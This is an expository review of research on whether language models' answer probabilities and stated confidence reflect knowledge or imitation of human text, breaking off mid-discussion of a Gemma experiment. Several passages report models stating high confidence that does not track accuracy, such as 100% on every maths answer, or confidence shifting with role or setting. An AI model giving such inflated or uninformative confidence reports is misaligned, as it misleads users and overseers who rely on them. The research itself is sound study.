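When a base model gives an answer a probability of 70%, it may lack information about the fact, or it may have that information and be predicting that 30% of writers get the fact wrong. Someone who sees only the probability can't tell which explanation is right.

### Two sources of a 70% answer

We can write the prediction as a mixture over possible facts f and kinds of author k:

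P(answer | question) = Σ_f Σ_k P(f) × P(k | question) × P(answer | f, k).

P(f) represents the model's uncertainty about the world. P(k | question) represents its uncertainty about who is writing, such as a textbook author, someone joking on a forum or someone setting an exam. The last term is the probability that an author of kind k gives this answer if f is the fact. For simplicity, the formula treats the fact and the author as independent. It describes what a good prediction has to take into account, but a network doesn't have to compute the terms separately.

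Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 70%. In one case, the model correctly represents A as true, but 30% of writers independently make the same mistake and write B. Two randomly chosen writers then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In the other case, every writer knows the answer, and the model assigns a 70% probability to that answer being A. Two writers then always agree, and the model is uncertain only about which answer they give.

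| | 30% of writers make the error | All writers know, the model is 70% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that two writers agree | 58% | 100% |
| Probability of A after one writer has answered A | 70% | 100% |
| Probability of A after one writer has answered B | 70% | 0% |
| How often A is true, over many such questions | 100% | 70% |

The bottom row means that an answer key gives some evidence about the source of the spread in a model's answers. Suppose the answers to which a model gave 70% probability on a trivia test all got that number from writers' errors, and most writers were right on each question. Those answers would be true nearly every time, and the model would look badly underconfident. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on trivia did not look badly underconfident. Most of the spread in their answers must therefore have come from missing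 information, unless the answers that 70% of writers agree on happen to be wrong about 30% of the time.

### Predicting pairs of answers

To separate the two sources on a single question, a researcher needs more than one probability. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the general relation. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. If a model is calibrated, the average entropy of its predictions q for the next token Y in context X is

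E[H(q)] = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q).

The first term on the right is variation that even a perfect predictor would face, and the second is information in the context that the model has failed to use. The model's entropy gives only their sum. If a model always gives each token its overall frequency in the language, nearly all of its uncertainty could come from failing to use the context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the calibration assumption on 45 versions of public base models. Recalibrating the predictions lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, so the assumption holds closely for next tokens.

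Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, illustrate the problem with a coin. A calibrated model may give heads 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Seeing one flip would change its prediction for the next flip only in the second case. To detect this difference, they train a model on two independent answers to each question and give it one answer while it predicts the other. The first answer doesn't help if the model already has the right distribution of answers, but a model that lacks information learns to "cheat" by copying it.

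They measure the cheating for an answer y by

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)],

where p(y | y) is the probability of y after another person has given y. In the example above, V is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.7) = 0 if writers err and 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21 if the model is unsure. Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a model calibrated on pairs, V equals the expected squared gap between the model's probability for y and the true share of people who would answer y. The ratio p(y) / p(y | y) is also useful. One minus this ratio is an upper bound on the chance that y is an answer nobody would give. It is 0 for A in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

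They tested the method on small images that more than 50 people each had labelled, using image classifiers instead of language models. The best version estimated the average squared gap, summed over the ten labels, at 0.054, and the actual gap was 0.052. Attributing all of a classifier's uncertainty to missing information gave far too high an estimate, 0.142 against an actual 0.065. They also trained a small language model from scratch on true statements about the digits of π, which said, for example, that a digit is even or how its name is spelled. The share of false statements in its output was generally slightly below the bound, as the theory predicts. However, some ratios were above 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model.

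The method separates missing information from variation among writers, but not truth from popular belief. In the case where 30% of writers make the error, the false answer B also has a ratio of 1, because real people give it. If every writer repeated the same myth and the model had learned this, V would be zero and the model would be confidently wrong.

Two other papers confirm that the extra answers are necessary. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained to predict pairs of answers can estimate only its total uncertainty if it has just one real answer per question. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea from pairs to larger groups of answers and also requires several independent answers per question. Ordinary web text rarely meets this condition because writers copy from each other. Two pages that repeat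 an error from the same source agree just as completely as two pages whose writers both know the fact.

Researchers can also train several models and see where they disagree, which needs no paired answers but misses any error the models share. In the image test, eight separately trained networks implied a gap of 0.014 when the actual gap was 0.053. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in the size of the Pythia base models reduces disagreement by about 37% and shared error by about 48%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the error in larger models, but models trained on text containing the same myth will still agree on it.

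Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked inside ordinary base models for a difference between uncertainty from missing information and uncertainty from text that can continue in many ways. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. They took tokens about which LLaMA 7B was uncertain and labeled the uncertainty as missing information if LLaMA 65B was nearly certain. A linear classifier trained on the smaller model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds at each layer while it processes text, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the smaller model's entropy alone. These tests left out borderline tokens, and including them lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%.

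They also tried a test that needs no training and closely resembles letting the model cheat. They gave the model the text followed by one of its own candidate tokens, then a marker for a new document, then the text again. A model that lacks information should be more likely to copy the candidate. The test reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B, but about 0.54, close to chance, with the Pythia models. So LLaMA's hidden states contain considerable information about the source of its uncertainty, but only some of it affects how readily the model copies. The labels depend on how confidently a larger model predicts the next token, though, and a larger model can be as confident in a widespread myth as in a fact.

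### Why trivia questions can't settle the matter

Suppose that 98% of the texts that answer a trivia question give the true answer, and that a model is 70% sure of that answer. The model would assign it a probability of 70% if the probability reflected only the model's information about the fact, and about 69% if the model were predicting what a writer would put. With 1,000 answers at this confidence, the random error in the measured accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points, so a reliability diagram could not show the difference.

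Newer tests have the same limitation. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested base and post-trained models on 7,731 facts from the database Wikidata, such as where a person died. They compared the probability of each true statement with those of plausible alternatives. The benchmark deliberately favours facts common enough to appear in many training texts. Most models were overconfident. The base model OPT-6.7B had a calibration error of 0.154 with a single wording, but 0.024 when they averaged the confidence over five wordings and counted a wording as zero if it led to a different answer. For the base model Gemma 7B, the error fell from 0.077 to 0.042. This change in method moved the error by several percentage points or more, which would hide a one-point difference between truth and text.

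Tests that could separate the two views need questions on which people disagree, or on which a common answer is false.

### Do models spread their answers as people do?

If a model imitates answers, it should be most uncertain where people's answers are most divided. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested this with 15 base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each. They had records of how people had answered three sets of multiple-choice questions:

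- 421 general knowledge questions, answered by older adults
- 504 reading comprehension questions
- 8,724 questions without a correct answer, such as naming something that protects you from the sun at the beach, with about 89 respondents each

For each question, they computed the entropy of the human answers and compared it with several measures of the model's uncertainty, most of them entropies of its next-token probabilities. The correlations were mostly positive but weak to moderate. On the general knowledge questions, the highest correlation for Gemma 2 9B was 0.32, so the two rankings share only about a tenth of their variance. Instruction tuning lowered the correlations on these questions for nearly every measure. Larger models were more accurate, but their uncertainty was no closer to people's.

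The questions without a correct answer are especially informative because there is no fact to know, so a model can only predict people's answers. On these questions, the correlations appeared consistently but were very weak. When the models answered the general knowledge questions in their own words, their uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer, which the researchers used as a measure of individual uncertainty.

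These results count against a simple form of answer imitation, in which a model's probabilities match the percentage of people who chose each option in a survey. They count less against imitation of text. Multiple-choice questions on the web that include answers usually give the answer key and seldom give those percentages, so a model that predicts such documents well should put its probability on the key. We would also expect a weak positive correlation without any imitation, since obscure facts are hard for people and rare in training text.

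Moore and colleagues found closer agreement with human uncertainty in the models' hidden states than in their answer probabilities. A linear regression on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B predicted the entropy of the human answers with a correlation of about 0.6. The hidden states therefore contain information about which questions divide people, or at least about features of questions that correlate with such division, and the answer probabilities only partly reflect it.

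The study also concludes that the models tended to be better calibrated than the people, whose calibration error was 0.226 on the multiple-choice general knowledge questions. This comparison is doubtful because the people never reported how sure they were. The study instead used one minus the normalised entropy of the human answers as human confidence, which is not a probability of being right. If 70% of people choose the right option and 10% choose each of the other three, this confidence is only about 0.32, so the measure gives a large error even though nobody has misjudged anything.

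### Common misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, covering 38 categories such as health, law and politics. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J, which are base models, and a model based on T5. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Many of the false answers repeated popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

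This was the clearest early evidence for answer imitation, since a larger model is better at predicting text, including the myths in it. But the human score complicates this explanation, because a model that imitated the people in the study would have been truthful 94% of the time. The models seem instead to have imitated the text in which such questions appear, and people who write about whether a superstition is true may be more likely than average to believe it.

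*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites follow-up work from 2022 which found that the trend with size was U-shaped, with truthfulness rising again in still larger models.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the answer options were listed, and larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. The mixture formula can explain how similar models could produce both results. Suppose that careful authors give the true answer 95% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. If the model assigns a careful author a probability of only 20% after a bare question, the true answer gets 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 35%. A list of lettered options looks like an exam, and might raise the probability of a careful author to 90%. The true answer then gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%, even though the model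 has the same information about the fact in both cases.

This explanation requires the model to have information about what a careful author would answer, even where the myth is the more likely continuation of the question alone. The result with options is therefore evidence against the view that a base model only stores the most common answer. It is weaker evidence that the model separates truth from error in general, because the options let it compare a myth directly with its correction, and corrections often have a recognisable style. Also, when Kadavath and colleagues put solved examples in a prompt, they took them from the test itself, so examples from TruthfulQA would have given the model a hint that the popular answer is usually wrong.

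### Training on contradictory answers

Researchers can't control how often each answer appears in web text or who gives it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. A model that only reproduced the frequencies of these solutions would give the correct one 50% of the probability.

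Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct solution by the combined probability of that solution and every wrong one the generator could have produced. Comparing the correct solution with only one of many wrong ones overstates the model's preference for it. If a model gives the correct solution 50% and splits the rest evenly among ten wrong ones, the correct solution is ten times as likely as each wrong one, but the model is no more likely to be right than wrong. In the largest model of the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 77.6% against a single wrong solution but only 59.0% against all of them.

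The result depended on the kind of error in the training text:

| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share of the correct solution, 86 million parameters | Share of the correct solution, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A random error each time | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| An error the model can predict from one digit of the problem | not tested | 43.1–44.7% |

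The models had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but none for correct solutions over a consistent false rule. When the error was predictable from a digit, the share of the correct solution fell below half, although the correct solution still had more probability than the particular error used in the text. Krestnikov can't tell whether probability moved to the false system or the models simply became less sure of the correct solution. In another experiment, one consistent false rule lost to the correct answer, which had 55.6%, so consistency alone may not determine which answer the models prefer.

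Frequency had a strong effect when the errors were consistent. The model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the texts used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. But when the errors were random, with four for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. The remaining 64% was spread over about eight possible errors on average, so the correct solution was still typically the most likely single answer.

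These are small models trained only on mathematics, but the experiment shows how imitation can produce accurate answers. People who know a fact give the same answer, while people who guess give different ones, so a model can be more accurate than its average source. This advantage disappears when people make the same mistake, which TruthfulQA's questions were written to test.

### Can a model learn which authors are reliable?

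A defender of the knowledge view can reply that real texts, unlike Krestnikov's, contain clues about their authors. An author who is right about vaccines is more likely to be right about the climate. A model that uses this pattern to predict text must represent something about which authors tell the truth, and can then apply that information to a new topic. Joshi and colleagues call a cluster of similar authors a persona.

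Their evidence from a large language model comes from Alpaca, which is post-trained. Before Alpaca answered a TruthfulQA question, a linear classifier could predict from its hidden states whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was about 65%, which is above chance but far from reliable. They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions. Its truthfulness on the others rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. The two sets of questions were factually unrelated, so Alpaca could not have learned the new answers from the training examples. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no such gain.

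Alpaca may instead have learned a pattern in the test. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. Making the model less truthful in general seems to have been easier than making it more truthful.

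Joshi and colleagues tested where personas come from by training a small model from scratch on arithmetic equations. Each equation named the agent who had written it, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the training text, some agents were truthful about nearly all operators and others about almost none. The model then gave true answers for a truthful agent even on an operator it had never seen that agent use. In another version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, and the model showed no clear pattern. It mostly gave false answers for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in the training text was wrong about the operator being tested.

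In the version with consistent agents, classifiers could recover both the true and false answers from the model's hidden states, whichever agent's name appeared in the equation. The model seemed to compute both answers and then output the one that matched the agent. This supports the reply's claim that a model can hold the true answer while giving a false one.

But the experiment can't show that the model represents truth itself, rather than what each group of agents says. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. If they had swapped the labels, the training text would have had the same structure and the model could have learned the same two groups, because only the labels made one group truthful. To identify the truthful group, a model would need further evidence in the text, such as that group's statements fitting better with calculations or reports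 of later events. Real text contains many such connections, but neither this experiment nor Krestnikov's measures how much a model uses them.

The reply therefore works best where reliable authors have features in common and are right. It explains how a base model could give a popular myth a low probability when the context suggests a careful author. The same mechanism would do little to prevent errors that careful authors share. Until the 1980s, medical textbooks commonly attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, but most ulcers are now known to come from a bacterium or from painkillers. A model trained only on earlier text could identify the most reliable medical authors perfectly and still give the wrong cause a high probability.

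## Are expressions of confidence copied from human text?

The argument that text prediction yields calibration applies to answer probabilities, not to the words and figures that express confidence. Suppose a forum post in the training text reads "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra". The loss rewards a model for predicting "fairly sure", a phrase that depends on how sure the writer was and how such writers talk. The loss doesn't compare this phrase with the model's own probability for Canberra. A model that predicted such phrases perfectly would express the writers' confidence, not its own. Its hedges might still correlate with its errors to some extent, because questions that make writers hedge are often hard for the model too.

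### Confidence words in the prompt

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that models pick up confidence language from human text. The main experiments used davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model. The researchers followed a trivia question with one of 50 expressions, such as "I'm certain it's", and let the model continue. The questions came from TriviaQA, Google searches, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and a list of capital cities. The researchers counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared within ten tokens.

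Davinci was less accurate after confident openings than after hesitant ones, although a good predictor of text should show the opposite pattern if confident writers tend to be right. Across the four sets, its accuracy was 40% after expressions that strengthen a claim and 47% after expressions that weaken one. On TriviaQA, it was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

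Most of the gap came from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. After "We realize it's", davinci named the right capital for 14% of countries, but after many other openings it named all of them correctly. Accuracy was higher after hedges than after emphatic expressions by 7.6 percentage points for davinci, and by less for the post-trained models text-davinci-003 (5.3 points) and GPT-4 (2.9 points).

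Zhou and colleagues tested two other explanations, that unusual phrases make poor prompts and that hedges raise the model's confidence in the right answer, and found little support for either. Accuracy was unrelated to how predictable each expression was to the model (the correlation was −0.03). Among the questions the model answered correctly, the right answer had slightly less probability after a hedge on three of the four sets, for example 53% against 55% on TriviaQA. Hedges also spread the remaining probability more evenly over the other candidates.

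These tests leave open a third explanation, which is that some of the strong expressions don't lead naturally to a name. "We realize it's" could easily begin "We realize it's a difficult time", and a model that continues this way fails the question for reasons unrelated to confidence. The predictability of the opening doesn't measure how naturally a name follows it. The results for single phrases suggest that this matters, since some emphatic expressions did well. On the *Jeopardy!* questions, "It must be" had the highest accuracy of all 50 expressions, and "Undoubtedly it's" was also among the best.

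### Where people write "I'm sure"

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They counted hedges and expressions of certainty in its posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions, while expressions of certainty were more than twice as common in questions. So people who sound certain on these sites often don't know the answer, and a model that learned this association would be less likely to produce a right answer after "I'm certain".

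Their counts look different when the most common phrase in each group is separated from the rest:

| Uses per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| All five hedges | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| The other four hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| All seven expressions of certainty | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| The other six expressions of certainty | 34.4 | 34.7 |

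Hedges are more common in answers than in questions, even when "I think" is excluded. Expressions of certainty are more common in questions only if "I know" is counted, and are otherwise equally common in both. People asking questions often use "I know" about something other than the answer, as in "I know this is a basic question". The counts are therefore a better explanation of why hedges might help than of why "I'm certain" hurts.

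Zhou and colleagues also read a sample of the posts. In questions, "I'm sure" often served to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, "I think" often softened an instruction, as in "I think this should work for you". People use these words to be polite and to fit in as well as to report how sure they are, so the words are only loosely related to the chance of being right. The words are also vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of human speakers in which "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%.

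Numerical expressions of confidence have similar problems. When Zhou and colleagues wrote "I'm 90% sure it's" before the answer, davinci got 57% of TriviaQA questions right. Accuracy was usually highest when the stated confidence was between 70% and 90%, and it fell at 100%. Of 100 passages from the Pile that contained "100%", 44 negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

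### Teaching a base model to hedge

In these experiments the researchers chose the confidence words and the model supplied the answer. A smaller experiment in the same paper tests imitation of confidence language more directly, because the model produces the confidence words itself. Zhou and colleagues put about 50 solved questions in GPT-3's prompt. In one version, they added a hedge such as "I think" after the answer whenever GPT-3's probability for the right answer was below 0.5. In the other, they added an expression of certainty whenever that probability was above 0.5. They then recorded when GPT-3 added the expression to its answers to 100 new trivia questions.

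| | GPT-3 added the expression | GPT-3 left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hedging version | 74% | 83% |
| Accuracy, certainty version | 80% | 79% |
| Entropy of answer probabilities, hedging version | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Entropy of answer probabilities, certainty version | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Expressed confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Hedged answers were somewhat less likely to be right, but answers with "I'm sure" were no more likely to be right than answers without it. The best hedge had an F1 score of 0.56 for appearing where it should, compared with 0.45 for random guessing.

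GPT-3's answer probabilities were more spread out when it hedged and more concentrated when it expressed certainty. So even in a base model, the choice of words was connected to the model's own predictions, which would not happen if it were only copying phrases. The connection may be indirect, though. GPT-3 could have learned from the examples to hedge on questions that look hard, and its answer probabilities would be more spread out on those questions anyway.

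Accuracy also depended on where the expression of confidence appeared, averaging 63% when it came before the answer and 80% when it came after. GPT-3 predicts each answer from the text before it, so a hedge that the model writes first can change the answer as well as describe it.

### Tracing stated confidence to training documents

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched models' training documents for the source of their stated confidence. This requires public training text, so they used post-trained models from the OLMo family and versions of Llama 3.1 post-trained on public data. They asked each model to answer a question and then to give the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer was correct.

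For each of 4,817 questions, the researchers retrieved two sets of ten training documents. The content set shared words with the question and the answer. The confidence set shared words with the instruction and the stated figure, and its documents could be on any topic. For a question about an escape from Alcatraz, the content set might include an article about the prison, and the confidence set a passage on confidence in some unrelated subject. The researchers searched the pre-training and post-training text separately.

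They then estimated each document's influence from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text shows how that loss would change if certain numbers in the model changed slightly. Here, those numbers were the vectors that represent the input tokens. If g₁ is the gradient for the training document and g₂ the gradient for the test text, the influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

influence = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖).

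A score near 1 means a small training step on the document would also make the test text more likely, while a score near 0 means the step would make almost no difference.

Each set has ten documents, which gives 100 pairs per question. Xia and colleagues divided the number of pairs in which the content document had the higher score by the number in which the confidence document did. A ratio below 1 means that the confidence document scored higher more often.

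| Instruction-tuned model | Ratio | Pairs won by content | Ratio, pre-training text only | Ratio with the stated confidence left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may mimic expressions of certainty instead of grounding its confidence in relevant material. But the two smaller models showed the opposite pattern, and none of the ratios is far from even. The OLMo2-13B result also depends on how one summarises the scores. Content documents had the higher score in fewer pairs, but their average influence was higher, presumably because a few scored very high.

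The last column shows a more serious problem. When Xia and colleagues removed the stated confidence from the test text and recalculated the scores, the ratios hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio barely depends on the stated confidence, so it can't explain why a model answered 0.9 rather than 0.6. Most of the test text consists of the question, the answer and the instruction, so the scores may mainly reflect how closely each document resembles those.

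The paper acknowledges other limits. Matching by shared words misses relevant documents that use different wording, a single document can belong to both kinds, and gradient estimates of influence are noisy for individual examples. The researchers also compared few models, so the idea that larger models rely more on generic confidence language is based mainly on one 13-billion-parameter model.

Even a perfect measurement of the ratio would not show whether a model's stated confidence reflects knowledge or imitation. A model could learn what "0.9" means from general text about confidence and then use it only when its answer is likely to be right. Its ratio would be below 1, although its confidence would be well founded. Conversely, a model that gives high confidence to any answer about a familiar topic might have a ratio well above 1.

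### Round numbers and high figures

The percentages that models give as their confidence also resemble the ones people use. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 and four post-trained models for answers and their confidence in them. Most of the stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Xiong, Hu and colleagues suggested that models might be imitating people, noting that Zhou and colleagues had found similar peaks in the percentages that appear in the Pile.

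The models' stated confidence contained little information about which answers were right. Averaged over eight sets of questions, AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4, where 0.5 is chance. A habit of stating high confidence can look like good calibration when most answers are right. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought gave every answer a confidence of 100% and got 93.6% right. Its calibration error was only 0.064, even though its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

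Models several generations later still express confidence mostly with a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models, all post-trained. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common confidence scores made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 most often gave a score of 95, and 85% of the answers with that score were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those were correct.

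Dai and Wang then changed the scale, a better test than counting round numbers. A model with only a rough estimate of its accuracy could reasonably round it, as people do when they say 50 but mean 47. But if the model is converting such an estimate to a scale, its answers should adapt when the scale changes. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet the models chose one of these 58% to 68% of the time. The share of answers well outside the scale ranged from 9% for GPT-5.2 to 21% for the smaller Qwen3 model.

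The researchers also tried a scale on which 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty. If a model were rescaling an estimate to fit, its confidence scores would cover the same share of this range as of the standard one. The central 90% of GPT-5.2's scores covered about 12% of the standard range but only 7% of this one. The models seem to favour particular high numbers regardless of how the scale is defined.

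It is less clear how informative the stated confidence figures are. Dai and Wang report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, which would be a large improvement on results from 2023. But the 0.79 they report for Gemini 3.1 Pro conflicts with their other results. The answers it gave with a confidence of 100 were hardly more accurate than its answers overall, and having so many answers tied at 100 would limit its AUROC to about 0.62. The evidence for fixed habits is therefore stronger than the evidence that the figures now separate right answers from wrong ones.

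*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same concentration in Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The paper calls these "base models", but they are post-trained reasoning models that had not yet received the paper's own training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies, and most of their wrong answers also came with high confidence.

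They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise, and the model still used only a few values. Wang and colleagues explain this with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which can only reward what the model produces. If a model states the confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the training signal for that value is

πᵢ × (expected reward for cᵢ − average expected reward).

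Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly half the time, and it states a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of replies and 0.5 in the other 2%. Under a Brier reward, stating 0.5 earns much more on average, but the training signal favoring it is about 13 times weaker than if the model used both figures equally often. A habit from earlier training can therefore persist even when a different behavior would earn more reward.

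### Does the overconfidence come from people?

High confidence figures could also come from post-training, which favours confident language. Ulmer and colleagues cite work showing that the reward models used in preference training scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative scores. The same work found a weaker preference for emphatic expressions in models without preference training. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of instruction-tuned models, also suggests that post-training may strengthen a default towards high confidence. In this account, the model learns to express confidence from human raters' preferences rather than from the way people write.

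Expressed confidence also depends on the format of the reply. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that lacked the evidence to answer still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it used numbers. These rates should not differ so much if both came from a single estimate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models' confidence figures for competing answers don't add up to 100%. When post-trained models rated the four options of a multiple-choice question separately, the average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the user had proposed the answers, and from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own.

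Language models' expressions of confidence only partly match people's. People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in three post-trained models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. Llama answered 90% of high-school biology questions correctly, with a calibration error of 2%, and 35% of expert physics questions, with a calibration error of 47%. A model that closely imitated how people's confidence responds to difficulty would have lowered its confidence more on the harder questions.

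### The speaker and the setting

If stated confidence is imitation, it should depend on who seems to be speaking. Xu and colleagues asked the three models to answer in different roles. The models gave higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy stayed about the same. Their confidence also followed social stereotypes. It was lower when they answered as a woman and higher when they answered as a middle-aged person.

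This closely fits the definition of imitation of confidence language, because the words change while the chance of being right does not. But the model was prompted to play a role, so the result is only weak evidence of how it expresses confidence when it isn't playing one. The result shows that a model can produce confidence language independently of its accuracy, but not that it always does.

Ulmer and colleagues found a similar effect with social settings. They asked six commercial post-trained models 250 trivia questions in scenes such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. Models that rarely expressed confidence in a neutral setting almost always did so when addressing a monarch. The calibration of the models' verbal and numerical expressions of confidence also varied widely between scenes, although the questions were the same.

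The same researchers compared how often expressions of confidence appear in human text and in the models' replies. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the human and model rankings scored 0.33 to 0.53 for common confidence words and 0.06 to 0.47 for confidence figures. This is moderate evidence that the vocabulary comes from people, although the researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those texts. People's choice of figures also depends on the setting. "100" is especially common in newspapers, which often quote people as being completely certain, and "50" is more common in books and online comments than in scientific papers.

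### Learned words and their use

A defender of the knowledge view can accept nearly all of this. A child learns "red" by hearing people use it, but then says it in response to colours, not in proportion to how often others have said it. Similarly, a model could learn "I'm fairly sure" from human text and use it when some internal signal indicates that its answer is probably right. Only evidence about when the model uses such expressions counts against this view, so the frequency of round numbers, which is evidence about where the expressions came from, does not.

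The results are mixed, but several findings are hard to reconcile with a model that merely repeats common phrases. GPT-3's answer probabilities differed between hedged and unhedged replies after only about 50 examples, and Lin, Hilton and Evans had already trained GPT-3 to give fairly well-calibrated confidence figures for arithmetic. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced stated confidence to an evaluation that forms around the answer, before the model writes the figure.

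A model's stated confidence may not reflect the information it has about whether its answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes of hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence on the same questions was near chance. Such a model expresses the same confidence in nearly every answer, so its confidence words would be uninformative even though it has the information needed to use them well.

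The evidence best fits a mixture of imitation and an internal signal, in proportions that differ between models. The vocabulary, the preference for round figures and the usually high confidence look like habits from human text, which post-training may reinforce. Within that narrow range, an internal signal can still raise or lower the stated confidence. The claim that these expressions are unrelated to the model's internal state is too strong even for GPT-3. But a change of role, setting or scale can shift stated confidence without changing accuracy, so a stated 95% can't be assumed to be the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

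## What inside the model produces a stated confidence?

When a model answers a question and then states 90% confidence in its answer, the figure could come from three places. The model could compute it when asked, by going back over the question and the answer. It could be the probability the model assigned to the answer while generating it. Or it could come from a separate evaluation of the answer, perhaps made before anyone asks for a rating. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from the ratings alone, so they change the model's hidden states and record what happens to the rating.

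### A signal at the token after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind, mainly on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Gemma first answered trivia questions. In a second run, the prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and then an instruction to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so the next token began the rating.

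Attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, lets each token draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens but not later ones. The hidden state at the line break can depend on the question and the answer, but not on the request for a rating that follows. If changing this state changes the rating, the model can't be computing the rating entirely after the request.

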